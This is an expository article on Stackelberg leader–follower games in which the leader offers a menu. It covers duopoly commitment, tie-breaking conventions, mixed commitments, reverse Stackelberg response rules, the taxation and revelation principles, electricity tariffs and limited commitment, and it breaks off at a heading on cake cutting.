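# Stackelberg games in which a leader offers a menu and followers choose from it

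## Leaders, followers, menus and the Stackelberg equilibrium

In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, moves first and cannot take the move back. The other players, the followers, see that move before choosing their own. The game is named after Heinrich von Stackelberg (1905–1946), a German economist whose 1934 book, published in English as *Market Structure and Equilibrium* (2011), dealt with markets that have only a few sellers or buyers. Researchers have since used the model for road tolls, electricity markets and police patrols.

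In many of these games, the leader's move is to offer a menu. A committee puts a bill before a legislature that may only accept or reject it. A regulator gives a company several contracts to choose among, a shop decides which products to show a customer, and a city decides which schools a family may apply to. The follower picks from the menu, and the leader's payoff depends on that choice. The reasoning is the same as in a market with two sellers, where it is easier to learn because each seller chooses a single number.

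### Two firms and the value of commitment

Two firms sell the same good, which costs nothing to make. If they bring q₁ and q₂ units to market, every unit sells for 1 − q₁ − q₂. Suppose they choose their quantities simultaneously, as in the model of Antoine Augustin Cournot (1838). A firm that expects its rival to sell q₂ earns q₁(1 − q₁ − q₂), which is largest at q₁ = (1 − q₂)/2. The same formula holds for the rival with the quantities swapped, so each firm's choice is the best response to the other's only when both sell 1/3. The price is then 1/3 and each firm earns 1/9.

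Now suppose firm 1 chooses first and firm 2 sees q₁ before choosing. Firm 2 still sells (1 − q₁)/2. Firm 1 can predict this, so it expects a profit of q₁(1 − q₁ − (1 − q₁)/2) = q₁(1 − q₁)/2, which is largest at q₁ = 1/2. Firm 2 then sells 1/4, the price falls to 1/4, and the leader earns 1/8 while the follower earns 1/16.

Leading therefore raises firm 1's profit by 1/8 − 1/9, or 1/72. Osborne (2004), in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, argues briefly that leading cannot hurt a firm whose rival has a single best answer to every output. The leader could always sell 1/3, the amount from the simultaneous game, and the follower would answer with 1/3 as well, so the leader's best output must earn at least 1/9. This argument compares leading with moving at the same time, and leading can still be worse than following. In Osborne's example, two interest groups buy the votes of three legislators.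 Each group values its own bill at 300, and a legislator with equal offers votes for the group that pays second. However the group that pays first spreads a budget of 300, two of the legislators receive at most 200 between them. The other group can match those two payments and win, so the first group does best to pay nothing.

The leader's extra profit in the duopoly depends on its being unable to change its output. Once firm 2 has settled on 1/4, firm 1 would rather sell 3/8 than 1/2, since that would earn it 9/64 instead of 8/64. But Osborne shows that being free to make this change hurts firm 1. If firm 2 knows that firm 1 can choose again at the end, it has no reason to pay attention to firm 1's opening choice of 1/2. Firm 1 will adapt to whatever firm 2 sells, so firm 2 is effectively the leader. Firm 2 sells 1/2, firm 1 sells 1/4, and firm 1 earns 1/16, which is half of what it earns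 when it cannot change its output and less than the 1/9 it earns when the firms move simultaneously.

Commitment means that the leader cannot change an announced move after the followers have chosen. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, strictly requires that the leader cannot backtrack and that the follower sees what the leader has committed to. Saying "I will sell 1/2" achieves nothing if the speaker would later gain by selling a different amount. Businesses often commit by spending money in advance. Bošanský, Brânzei and colleagues (2015), in *Computation of Stackelberg Equilibria of Finite Sequential Games*, mention a firm that opens a shop before its competitors do. A leader that promises or threatens to respond to later events needs some way to bind itself to do so, and some leaders can bind themselves only in part.

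The requirement that the follower sees the leader's move is more disputed. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that the advantage of moving first disappears if the follower's view of the move is even slightly noisy. In the duopoly, suppose firm 2 is certain that firm 1 sells 1/2. If it then observes a different number, it will attribute the difference to noise and still sell 1/4. But if firm 2 sells 1/4 whatever it observes, firm 1 prefers to sell 3/8, so 1/2 and 1/4 are not an equilibrium. *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (van Damme and Hurkens, 1997) replied that Bagwell's result holds only if the players never randomise. His game also has an equilibrium with some randomising, which is close to the Stackelberg outcome when the noise is small. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* reported an experiment on four versions of a game much like Bagwell's,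 with signals of different quality, and found no support for his prediction among experienced players. The first-mover advantage therefore seems more robust than Bagwell's theorem suggests. The problem mostly disappears in menu games, since a follower can hardly choose from a menu without reading it.

Stackelberg did not expect one firm to lead for long. Wako and Ohta, in *Bowley Duopoly under Vertical Relations*, quote his prediction that the firm that gave in will eventually make a new bid for dominance. Both firms then try to lead, and in the example above each sells 1/2 and the price drops to zero. The modern Stackelberg game instead takes the leader as given. For menus this is usually a fair assumption, because a law, a contract or the ownership of the goods settles who makes the offer.

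### Best replies, equilibrium and ties

The general definitions follow the duopoly closely. Let the leader choose a move x, and let the follower, having seen x, choose a move y. Write u(x, y) for the leader's payoff and v(x, y) for the follower's. A best reply to x is a move y that gives the follower at least as much as any other move available after x. If there is exactly one, call it r(x). The leader's problem is then to

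maximise u(x, r(x)) over all x.

A Stackelberg equilibrium is a solution x* of this problem together with the reply r(x*), and the leader's value is u(x*, r(x*)). In the duopoly, r(q₁) = (1 − q₁)/2, the equilibrium is (1/2, 1/4), and the leader's value is 1/8.

Caruso, Lignola and Morgan (2019), in *Regularization and Approximation Methods in Stackelberg Games and Bilevel Optimization*, connect this to subgame perfect equilibrium, the standard solution for games that unfold in steps. There the follower's strategy is the whole function r, including the replies to moves that the leader never makes. Those replies matter because they are the leader's reason for not making the moves. In the lecture notes *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization*, Salas (2024) offers a reading in which the leader simply has an optimisation problem that includes a model of how somebody else will react, and there is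 no real game. This reading is useful in applications, where the leader's calculation can be no more reliable than the model of the follower.

The definition is incomplete, however, because the follower may have more than one best reply to x. In that case r(x) is not a single reply, and the leader's problem has no definite answer. Caruso and colleagues give an example in which the leader chooses between T and B and the follower chooses between Q and R. The follower's cost is always zero, so every reply is a best reply. The leader wants to minimize its own cost. T costs the leader 2 if the follower plays Q and 3 if the follower plays R, while B costs 1 after Q and 4 after R.

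An optimistic leader assumes that ties will be broken in the leader's favor, so plays B and expects a cost of 1. A pessimistic leader assumes that ties will be broken the other way, so plays T, which guarantees a cost of at most 3. The leader's best move and its value both depend on a choice to which the follower is indifferent. The optimistic version is also called the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, and the pessimistic version the weak Stackelberg equilibrium.

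How much this matters depends on whether the leader can break the tie by giving up a small amount. In the ultimatum game, which Osborne analyses, one person offers another some part x of a sum c. If the other accepts, the proposer keeps c − x, and if not, both get nothing. After an offer of zero the responder is indifferent. If the responder would accept zero, the proposer offers zero and keeps everything. If the responder would refuse zero but accept any positive amount, the proposer has no best offer, because half of any positive offer would do better. Yet the proposer can get as close to c as she likes by making the offer small enough, so the two conventions give the same value c. The leader facing T and B cannot break the tie with a small concession, so the gap between 1 and 3 remains.

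A leader may also commit to a lottery. In Conitzer's example the leader plays Up or Down and the follower Left or Right, and the payoffs, the leader's first, are (1, 1) for Up and Left, (3, 0) for Up and Right, (0, 0) for Down and Left, and (2, 1) for Down and Right. Without commitment, the leader does better with Up whatever the follower plays, so the follower expects Up and plays Left, and the leader gets 1. If the leader commits to Down, the follower plays Right and the leader gets 2. If the leader commits to playing Down with probability 0.51 and Up otherwise, the follower still plays Right, and the leader gets 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49 on average. This works only if the follower knows the odds and has not seen the draw, since a follower who saw "Up" come out would switch to Left. Police patrols meet this condition rather well. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita,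 Jain and colleagues, 2009) describes a program that has drawn up random schedules for vehicle checkpoints on the airport's access roads since August 2007, and for dog patrols in its terminals since November 2007. Someone who watches the roads for weeks can learn how often the police stand on each of them, but not where they will stand tomorrow.

Ties matter again when the leader can commit to a lottery. As the probability of Down falls towards one half, the leader's payoff in Conitzer's game rises towards 2.5, but at exactly one half the follower is indifferent and may play Left, which gives the leader only 0.5. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, showed that with lotteries the leader's equilibrium payoffs are, taken as a set, at least as high as in the simultaneous game. They also showed that the optimistic and pessimistic values coincide in almost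 all finite games, because the leader can shift the odds slightly to make the desired reply strictly better. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, showed that if payoffs are drawn at random from any continuous distribution, then with probability one the leader's best commitment is either a single definite move or a lottery at which the follower has another best reply that leaves the leader worse off. A sensible leader will therefore stop a little short of such a lottery, playing Down with probability 0.51 rather than 0.5, and the same reasoning applies to an offer that is only just acceptable.

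### When the leader's move is a menu

Now suppose the leader announces a menu M, which contains some of the options on a list. The follower takes the best option in M or, if nothing there is good enough, the outside option, which is what the follower gets by taking nothing from the menu. The leader receives u of the follower's pick. In the notation above, the move x is the set M, and the reply r(M) is the follower's pick.

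Menus also cover many arrangements in which the follower reports something, such as a cost or a need, and the leader responds according to a scheme fixed in advance. Each possible report leads to some outcome, so a follower who knows the scheme is choosing among outcomes. *Decomposing Common Agency* (2026) restates the general result, known as the menu theorem and due to Peters and to Martimort and Stole. Even when several leaders deal with one follower, any equilibrium outcome of such schemes is also an equilibrium outcome of a game in which the leaders offer menus.

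Here is an example with three options. The follower may be of either of two types, which differ in their tastes.

| Option | Leader's payoff | First type's payoff | Second type's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 8 | 1 |
| Outside option | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose the leader is certain to face the first type. The leader most prefers A, but the first type gets only 1 from A and 3 from walking away, so the leader gets 0 by offering A alone. If the leader offers all three options, the follower chooses C and the leader gets 3. The leader does best by offering B alone. The follower accepts because B gives 4, more than the 3 from walking away, and the leader gets 7.

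With one leader and one follower of known tastes, a single option always does as well for the leader as any longer menu. Suppose the follower picks option a from a menu M. The follower then likes a at least as much as everything else in M and at least as much as the outside option. If the leader removes everything else from the menu, a is still a best reply and the leader still gets u(a). (If the follower would have taken the outside option, an empty menu gives the same result.) The argument holds under either convention for ties, because removing options can eliminate a tied reply that is bad for the leader but cannot create a new one. The leader can therefore drop the options that the follower likes less than the outside option and offer whichever of the rest is best for the leader.

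The ultimatum game has this form, with a single option and an outside option of zero, and it is the best-known case in which people do not behave as the simple calculation predicts. Osborne reports the first experiment, which Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze ran with 42 economics students in Cologne in the late 1970s. Proposers asked for 65 per cent of the sum on average, and for 69 per cent when they repeated the game a week later. Responders turned down nearly a fifth of the offers, including one of 3 marks out of 7. Plainly some people would rather have nothing than accept an insulting share. The result about single options still holds, because it requires only that the leader knows how the follower ranks the options, for whatever reason. But the refusals suggest that leaders often lack this knowledge. Osborne observes that even a taste for fairness cannot explain the refusals by itself,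 since a proposer who knew of it would never make an offer that the responder would refuse. To explain refusals in equilibrium, we must assume that people differ and that the proposer cannot tell whom she is facing.

In that situation, longer menus begin to benefit the leader. Suppose the two types in the table are equally likely, and the leader knows this but not which type it faces. These are the eight possible menus.

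| Menu | First type takes | Second type takes | Leader's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | B | A | 8.5 |
| A, B, C | C | A | 6.5 |
| A, C | C | A | 6.5 |
| A | outside option | A | 5 |
| B | B | outside option | 3.5 |
| C | C | outside option | 1.5 |
| B, C | C | outside option | 1.5 |
| nothing | outside option | outside option | 0 |

The menu with A and B earns 8.5 on average, and each type picks the option that the leader would have chosen for it. Such a menu is incentive-compatible, meaning that each type does best by picking the option designed for it. Adding C lowers the average to 6.5, because the first type switches from B to C. A longer menu is therefore better only up to a point. *Screening with Discrete Types and Discrete Contracts* (2025) notes that, in general, adding contracts that no type chooses doesn't change the leader's payoff.

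In this example, the leader loses nothing by not knowing the follower's type. A leader who could recognise the types would sell B to the first and A to the second, and would also average 8.5. If the second type's payoff from B is 6 instead of 2, that type prefers B to A, so both types take B from the menu with A and B, and the average is 7. No other menu does better. If the leader can add a payment to A, a payment of 1 makes the second type indifferent between A and B. If that type then chooses A, the average is (7 + 9)/2 = 8, which is still 0.5 less than the leader would average by recognising the types.

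The single-option result also holds only if there is one leader. *On Competing Sellers with Substitutable Goods* (2026) considers a seller who fixes a menu in anticipation of a rival's response. Even when everybody knows the buyer's tastes, the first seller can benefit from including options that the buyer never takes, because they deter the rival from moves that would hurt the first seller.

A single leader has three further reasons to offer more than one item. One is that a follower's choice may be partly random, at least from the leader's point of view. A customer who buys one product today might have bought another tomorrow. Suppose a customer is equally likely to take any product on display or to buy nothing. Displaying one product then leads to a sale half the time, and adding a second raises this to two-thirds. The second product is worth displaying unless it earns so much less than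 the first that the leader loses more from customers who switch to it than it gains from the extra sales.

Capacity may also be limited. Suppose two followers of the first type choose in turn from one posted menu, with a single unit of each option. If the menu holds only B, one follower takes it, the other leaves, and the leader gets 7. If it holds B and C, one follower takes C, the other takes B, and the leader gets 10, although adding C would lower the leader's payoff from a lone follower of the same type. With more than one follower, the choices can also affect each other, and a single menu may then have several equilibria.

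Finally, feasibility constraints may link the options, so that the leader cannot offer one without offering another. When one person cuts a cake in two and lets somebody else choose a piece, the menu consists of the two pieces. The cutter can choose only where to cut, and that choice determines both pieces.

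## The three-phase form: announce, choose, carry out

Many leaders still have something to do after the follower acts. An electricity company reads the meter and sends a bill, and an employer looks at the year's sales and pays a bonus. Such a leader can announce beforehand how it will respond to each possible action. The game then has three phases: the leader announces a response rule, the follower acts, and the leader carries out the response the rule prescribes. Cake cutting has no third phase, because the cutter has nothing more to do once somebody else has taken a piece.

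As before, x is the leader's move and y the follower's. A response rule γ assigns a leader's move γ(y) to every possible y. A follower who knows the rule chooses y to maximize v(γ(y), y), and the leader looks for the rule that leads to the largest u(γ(y), y). The ordinary Stackelberg game is the special case in which the rule is constant, so the leader makes the same move whatever the follower does. A leader that can commit to any rule can therefore do at least as well as one that can commit only to a move.

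Ho, Luh and Muralidharan (1981), in *Information Structure, Stackelberg Games, and Incentive Controllability*, called this the reversed Stackelberg problem, because the follower acts first even though the leader announces first. For them, the leader is the player who announces first, regardless of who acts first. They gave two reasons for wanting such a rule: the follower's act may affect the leader's payoff directly, or the follower may know something that its act would reveal. Later authors also call this a "reverse" or "inverse" Stackelberg game.

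The mathematics is about ten years older. Yu. B. Germeier, of the Computing Center of the USSR Academy of Sciences, published a theorem on this game in 1971, and Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Game with a hierarchy structure* explains his numbering. In Γ1 the first player announces a move, as in the ordinary Stackelberg game. In Γ2 the first player announces a rule. In Γ3 the second player forms a rule of its own, and the first player announces how it will respond to that rule. Germeier judged each game by the payoff that the first player can guarantee, which corresponds to the pessimistic convention for ties. The first player does at least as well in Γ3 as in Γ1, and at least as well in Γ2 as in Γ3. Any longer chain of rules about rules guarantees the first player the same payoff as either Γ2 or Γ3. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026), a survey by the head of a neighbouring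 Russian school, gives Germeier priority for the general theorem but adds that economists reached the same set-up independently in the same years, in models of income tax and insurance.

### A worked example

*Reverse Stackelberg Games, Part I* (Groot, De Schutter and Hellendoorn, 2012) adopts an example from *Phenomena in Inverse Stackelberg Games, Part 1* (Olsder, 2009). The leader chooses a real number x, the follower chooses a real number y, and each wants a low cost. The leader's cost is (y − 5)² + x², and the follower's is x² + y² − xy. The leader would most like x to be 0 and y to be 5, which would make the leader's cost zero.

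In the ordinary game the leader announces x and the follower then minimises x² + y² − xy. The derivative with respect to y is 2y − x, so the follower chooses y = x/2. If the leader announces its favourite x = 0, the follower also chooses 0, and the leader's loss is 25. The leader does better by minimising (x/2 − 5)² + x², whose derivative, (x/2 − 5) + 2x, is zero at x = 2. The follower then chooses y = 1, so the leader's loss is 16 + 4 = 20 and the follower's is 4 + 1 − 2 = 3.

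Now let the leader announce the rule x = 2y − 10. The follower's cost becomes

(2y − 10)² + y² − (2y − 10)y = 3y² − 30y + 100,

and its derivative, 6y − 30, is zero at y = 5. The follower chooses 5, the rule prescribes x = 0, and the leader pays nothing. A few of the follower's possible choices show why it goes along with this.

| Follower chooses y | Rule prescribes x | Follower's cost | Leader's cost |
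|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | 100 | 125 |
| 3 | −4 | 37 | 20 |
| 4 | −2 | 28 | 5 |
| 5 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 28 | 5 |

The follower picks the row with the smallest loss, but its loss is large in every row. Compared with the ordinary game, the leader gains 20 and the follower's loss rises by 22, from 3 to 25.

### Rules are menus of pairs

The table is a menu. Each row pairs an act of the follower with the leader's response to it, so the follower chooses a pair by choosing an act. Any response rule γ can be read as a menu that lists all pairs (y, γ(y)), where y is the follower's act.

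Turning a menu of pairs into a rule takes more care, because a rule must prescribe a response to every act the follower can take, while a menu can leave acts out. For each act on the menu, the leader keeps the listed response, or the one the follower likes best if there are several. For each missing act, the leader announces a response bad enough that the follower will not take that act. A rule can therefore replace a given menu if the leader has bad enough responses available.

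*Inverse Stackelberg Solutions for Games with Many Followers* (Averboukh, 2014) proves which outcomes a leader can induce by threatening bad responses to the follower's other acts. Whatever rule the leader announces, the follower can guarantee itself a payoff L by choosing the act whose worst case is least bad. The leader can induce a pair (x, y), where y is the follower's act and x is the leader's response, exactly when the pair gives the follower at least L. If the pair gave less, the follower would choose the act that guarantees L instead. If it gives L or more, the leader can announce that it will respond to y with x and to any other act with whatever is worst for the follower. Every deviation then yields at most L, so y is a best reply. The leader can therefore replace its search over all possible response rules with a search for the pair it likes best among those that give the follower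 at least L.

In Averboukh's example, the leader chooses x and the follower chooses y, both between −1 and 1. The leader's payoff is x − y and the follower's is x + y. In the ordinary game the follower chooses y = 1 whatever the leader does, so the leader chooses x = 1 and gets 0, while the follower gets 2. The follower can guarantee itself 0 by choosing y = 1, since the leader's harshest response is x = −1. Of the outcomes that give the follower at least 0, the leader's best is x = 1 and y = −1, which gives the leader 2. To reach it, the leader announces that it will respond to y = −1 with x = 1 and to anything else with x = −1. The follower then gets 0 from either y = −1 or y = 1, so the result depends on the optimistic assumption that it breaks the tie in the leader's favor. The leader can avoid this problem by responding with x = 1 to y = −0.99 instead, which gives the follower 0.01 and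 the leader 1.99.

This restates the previous section's result about single options. The leader needs only one pair, and the guarantee L serves as the outside option. With several followers, each must get at least what it could guarantee itself given what the others do, and Averboukh assumes that the followers' choices are best responses to one another.

If the leader can also pay the follower, the problem becomes easier still. The leader can then pick a pair that gives the follower v < L and pay the difference, for a payoff of u − (L − v). The only added constraint is that L − v can't exceed the most the leader is able to pay.

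### Straight-line rules and the right to leave

The rule x = 2y − 10 is a straight line, and it does not punish every deviation as hard as possible. Its slope comes from the follower's costs at the leader's favourite pair, x = 0 and y = 5. There, a small increase h in y adds about 10h to the follower's cost, and a small increase k in x subtracts about 5k. If x rises by 2h whenever y rises by h, these effects cancel, so the follower gains nothing by moving a little way in either direction. Because the follower's cost is convex, meaning that it curves upwards like a bowl, larger moves don't help either.

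*Reverse Stackelberg Games, Part II* (Groot, De Schutter and Hellendoorn, 2012) shows that a straight-line rule reaches the leader's optimum if the follower's cost is smooth and convex, strictly convex near the desired pair, and affected by the leader's move there. The last requirement matters most, because a leader whose moves do not affect the follower has nothing to promise or threaten. The convexity requirement is more for convenience, and Groot and colleagues warn that real problems often fail to meet it.

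Most of this engineering literature leaves out the follower's right to walk away. In the example, a follower who could leave at a cost of 3 would never accept a rule that costs it 25. The leader would then have to choose among the pairs that cost the follower at most 3. The best of these for the leader, roughly x = 0.64 and y = 1.96, costs it about 9.6. So by announcing a rule, the leader can still cut its own cost from 20 to less than 10 while leaving the follower as well off as in the ordinary game.

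### Followers whose type the leader cannot see

So far the leader has known what the follower wants. If it does not, it can ask, and the equivalence between rules and menus shows what it can achieve by asking. Suppose a ministry distributes steel. A factory may request up to 10 tonnes, and the ministry delivers 80 per cent of any request. A factory that needs 6 tonnes and cannot store any extra will request 7.5. Each factory is in effect choosing a delivery between 0 and 8 tonnes. The ministry could instead announce that every factory can have what it asks for, up to 8 tonnes. The deliveries would be the same, and no factory would have a reason to misstate its needs.

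The general statement is known as the taxation principle. In any scheme that turns people's reports into outcomes, the outcomes one person can bring about by varying their report, with everyone else's reports fixed, form a menu. This menu does not depend on what the person reports. The person has no reason to lie if and only if the scheme always picks the option on the menu that is best for the reported type. A government that cannot observe people's abilities therefore does not need to ask about them. It can publish the tax due on each income and let people decide how much to earn.

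In 1969, V. N. Burkov of the Institute of Control Sciences in Moscow formulated the same idea, the fair play principle, for economic planning. The planner gives each agent the plan that is best for that agent according to the agent's report, chosen from a set that the report cannot change. As Novikov recounts, Burkov and Enaleev proved in 1985 that truthful reporting is best for every agent, whatever the others report, if and only if the scheme has this form. With one agent, the planner loses nothing by using a fair play scheme, since for any other scheme, some fair play scheme serves the planner at least as well. With several agents whose best reports depend on each other's types, the planner may sometimes do worse, and Burkov's school regards the question of whether the planner loses anything in general as open.

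Western economists know the result for one agent as part of the revelation principle, the principle that a planner need only consider schemes in which honesty is a best reply. Roger Myerson, who shared the 2007 economics prize for work in this field, credits it to at least five sets of authors, including himself, in an account on the Nobel Prize website (2018). Their papers appeared between 1977 and 1981, about a decade after the fair play principle, but researchers in the two traditions did not cite each other at the time.

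Su, Baldi and De Schutter (2016), in *Optimal Nonlinear Solutions for Reverse Stackelberg Games with Incomplete Information*, also build a rule directly for followers with private types. The leader announces the rule, the follower responds or quits, and the leader then makes the move it promised. To build the rule, they first find a pair of moves for each type, one for the leader and one for the follower, such that every type is willing to take part and none prefers another type's pair. They then look for a curve that passes through all these pairs and contains no pair that any type would prefer to its own. In a numerical example with two types, some of the curves they tried were too crude and included pairs that the second type preferred, so that type would have done better by not choosing the move intended for it.

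All of this assumes that the leader eventually sees what the follower does. Myerson's general principal-agent problem of 1982 drops that assumption as well. Gan, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agency*, set it out as a sequence of steps:

1. The principal announces a scheme π, where π(x, a; θ) is the probability that it will play x and recommend action a to an agent who reports type θ.
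2. The agent, whose true type only it knows, reports a type.
3. The principal draws x and a from the scheme, plays x and recommends a.
4. The agent takes whatever action it likes, unseen by the principal.

The principal's announced response comes in the middle of this game, after the report and before the action. It can depend on what the agent says but not on what the agent goes on to do. The principal must therefore make it worthwhile for the agent both to report honestly and to follow the recommendation. Write V(x, a; θ) for the agent's payoff. Then for every true type θ and every false report θ′, the scheme must satisfy

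Σ π(x, a; θ) V(x, a; θ) ≥ Σ π(x, a; θ′) max_b V(x, b; θ),

where the sums run over all x and a. The left side is what an honest and obedient agent expects. The right side is what the agent expects if it pretends to be θ′ and then, once it has seen x, does whatever suits it best.

The unknowns in these conditions are the probabilities π, and each is multiplied only by known numbers. If there are finitely many types, moves and actions, the leader can therefore find the best scheme by solving a linear program, which computers can do quickly even when the program is large. By contrast, Gan and colleagues cite a 2006 result of Conitzer and Sandholm that finding the best single strategy against a follower of unknown type is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in all large cases. So the leader does at least as well with a different response for each type as with one response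 for all of them, and the best scheme is also easier to find.

### Electricity tariffs and road tolls

An electricity tariff is a familiar response rule. The customer decides how much to use, and the company responds with a bill. Ho and colleagues analysed the declining-block tariff, in which later units cost less than the first ones. In their model, the company has limited capacity and a regulator caps its profit per unit sold.

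Suppose a customer facing a price p per unit buys 10 − p units. Generating q units costs q²/8, capacity is 8 units, and the regulator caps profit at 2 per unit. If the company can set only one price, it must charge 10 − q to sell q units, and it can meet the profit cap only by selling at least about 7.1 units. Selling more than that lowers its profit, so it sells about 7.1 units at about 2.9 each, for a profit of about 14.2.

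Now suppose the company charges 4 for each of the first four units and 2 for each unit after that. The customer values the fourth unit at 6, so they buy the whole first block and continue until one more unit is worth only 2, at 8 units. The bill is 24 and generation costs 8, so the company earns 16, the most that the regulator allows at full capacity. The customer's gain, the value of the electricity minus the bill, falls slightly, from 25.3 to 24. A standing charge of 8 plus a flat 2 per unit would lead to the same consumption and bill, so the company is indifferent between the two schedules.

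A rule may get close to the leader's optimum without reaching it. In a model of internet pricing by Shen and Başar, which Groot and colleagues describe, the provider sets a price that depends on how much bandwidth the customer uses. No rule induces the provider's ideal outcome exactly, but rules can come arbitrarily close.

Road tolls are a less clear case. Staňková's doctoral thesis (2009) studied toll design as an inverse Stackelberg game, and Staňková, Olsder and Bliemer compared several tolls on a network of three roads, one of them free. According to Groot and colleagues, a toll proportional to the traffic on a road served the road authority better than a toll that was constant or varied only with time. But one driver hardly changes the flow on a motorway, so each driver faces a price and not much of a menu. Because all drivers in the study were alike and the authority faced no uncertainty,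 it could have worked out the same tolls in advance and published them as a timetable, and the same traffic should still have been an equilibrium. The advantage of the proportional toll presumably arose because the comparison included only a few kinds of timetable. A toll that depends on traffic has a clearer advantage when the authority doesn't know how many people will drive that day.

### Whether the leader will carry out the rule

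A rule works only if the follower believes the leader will carry it out in the third phase. In the worked example, the leader's own cost is always lowest at x = 0, whatever the follower has done. If the follower chooses 4, the rule prescribes x = −2, which gives the leader a cost of 5 instead of 1. If the follower chooses 0, the rule prescribes x = −10, which gives the leader a cost of 125 instead of 25. A follower who expects the leader to abandon the rule will therefore expect x = 0 and choose y = 0. This leaves the leader with a cost of 25, which is worse than the 20 it gets by committing to the plain move x = 2.

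The simplest rule is to threaten a severe penalty for every act but one. Ho and colleagues objected that carrying out the penalty may damage the leader too, so the follower may not believe the threat. In the example, the leader could announce x = 0 if the follower chooses 5 and x = 6 otherwise. The follower's best alternative is 3, which gives it a cost of 27, so it chooses 5, which gives it a cost of 25. But if it chooses 4.9 by mistake, the severe rule requires the leader to play 6, at a cost to the leader of about 36, while the straight-line rule requires it to play −0.2, at a cost of 0.05. Both rules have the same effect on a follower who believes them and makes no mistakes, but a leader is much more likely to stick to the second after a small deviation. That's a good reason to prefer a long menu with graded consequences to a single option backed by a threat, even when the leader knows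 the follower's tastes.

*Closed-loop equilibria for Stackelberg games* (2024), which studies continuous-time games, finds that if the leader can punish the follower effectively without lowering its own payoff, the problem reduces to the "first-best" case, in which the follower's freedom to choose does not hurt the leader. An electricity bill comes close to such a punishment, since the company gains from collecting it.

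However, promises can be as hard to believe as threats. Once the customer in the example has used 8 units, the company would rather charge 4 per unit for all of them and collect 32 instead of 24. A customer who expected this would buy only 6 units. The published tariff therefore needs a regulator or a court to enforce it, because customers would have no reason to rely on it if the company could rewrite its bills.

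The leader must also be able to observe the acts it responds to. Buchholtzer and De Lara (2025), in *Games in Product Form for Demand Response Modelling*, argue that studies of electricity pricing often overlook who knows what when decisions are made. In one of their examples, the supplier sets peak and off-peak prices once, at the start of the year, and the consumer then decides how much to use on each of 365 days. They treat this as 366 separate decisions and specify what the decision-maker has observed before each one. In such a model, a rule can treat two acts differently only if the leader can tell them apart. If the meter shows only the month's total, for example, the company cannot charge more for evening use.

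### Leaders who can commit only in part

Some leaders can rule out some of their own moves but cannot commit to a single one. A firm that builds a large factory, for example, rules out some choices but can still decide later how much to produce. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* (Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, 2024) models this with a collection of subsets that together cover all the leader's possible actions. In the first period, the leader publicly picks one subset. In the second, leader and follower choose their actions simultaneously, and the leader must stay within the subset it picked. The subsets are a menu for the leader itself. If every subset contains a single action, the result is the Stackelberg game, and if the only subset contains all the actions, it is the simultaneous game.

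In their duopoly, unlike the one in the previous section, a firm's unit costs fall as it produces more. A firm that produces x while its rival produces y earns x − xy − 0.6x², and neither produces more than 5/3. If the firms choose simultaneously, each produces 5/11 and earns about 0.124. A leader that can commit fully produces 1 and earns 0.4.

Suppose first that the leader can commit only to producing less than 3/2 or to producing at least 3/2. If it picks the lower range, the outcome is the same as in the simultaneous game. If it picks the upper range, the follower produces nothing, and the leader would like to produce less than 3/2 but can't, so it produces 3/2 and earns 0.15. This is somewhat more than it earns in the simultaneous game, so it picks the upper range, but it is far less than it would earn with full commitment. Bizzotto and colleagues prove that whenever the subsets divide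 the leader's range into separate intervals, the leader's payoff lies between its lowest simultaneous payoff and its Stackelberg payoff.

The result changes if a subset has a gap in it. Suppose the leader chooses between two subsets, one containing the outputs above 1/8 and up to 1/3, and the other containing everything else. If the leader picks the first, it produces 1/3 and earns about 0.081. If it picks the second, there are two equilibria. In one, both firms produce 5/11 and the leader earns 0.124. In the other, the follower expects the leader to produce only 1/8, so it produces about 0.73. Against that output, the leader would like to produce about 0.23, but that amount lies in the gap. Its best available output is 1/8, as the follower expected, and it earns only 0.024. A leader that fears this equilibrium picks the first subset and earns 0.081, about a third less than it would earn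 with no power to commit.

The leader loses because of what the follower expects and because the leader cannot prove those expectations wrong by producing 0.23. The loss would disappear if the leader could also decline to commit, because it could then always secure its lowest simultaneous payoff. It would also disappear under an optimistic convention, in which the players always settle on the equilibrium that is best for the leader.

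How strongly each firm reacts to the other also matters. Bizzotto and colleagues show that, under some regularity conditions, the leader can earn less than its simultaneous-move payoff if the product of the slopes of the two firms' best replies exceeds 1/2. Here the product is about 0.69. In the duopoly of the previous section, each slope is −1/2, so the product is only 1/4, and their theorem implies that the leader earns at least its simultaneous-move payoff of 1/9 with any collection of subsets.

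The same results hold when the leader chooses a definite action but the follower learns only which subset contains it. In the example with the gap, the follower might learn only that the leader's output is not between 1/8 and 1/3. It could still believe that the leader had produced 1/8, and the leader could again earn less than in the simultaneous game.

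## Dividing a cake: one person cuts and the other chooses

When one person cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece, the cutter is committed to the offer because the cut can't be undone and the chooser sees both pieces. The method is at least as old as the story of Abraham and Lot, who divided the land of Canaan this way. *Playing Divide-and-Choose Given Uncertain Preferences* (Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser, 2022) describes a modern version, the buy-sell agreement. One partner in a real-estate company might propose two bundles, one with a building and a duty to pay $1.5 million, and the other with a different building and the right to receive that sum. The other partner must take one of the two. In the United States, partners who are splitting up often use a version of this agreement that lawyers call the "Texas Shootout", according to *Symmetric Divide-and-Choose* (Van Essen and Wooders,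 2024).

The cutter is the leader, the chooser is the follower, and the two pieces are the menu. The second piece serves as an outside option, since the chooser gets it if he refuses the first. The cutter can therefore give away any piece that is worth at least half the cake to the chooser, and she keeps the other.

### The safe cut and the Stackelberg cut

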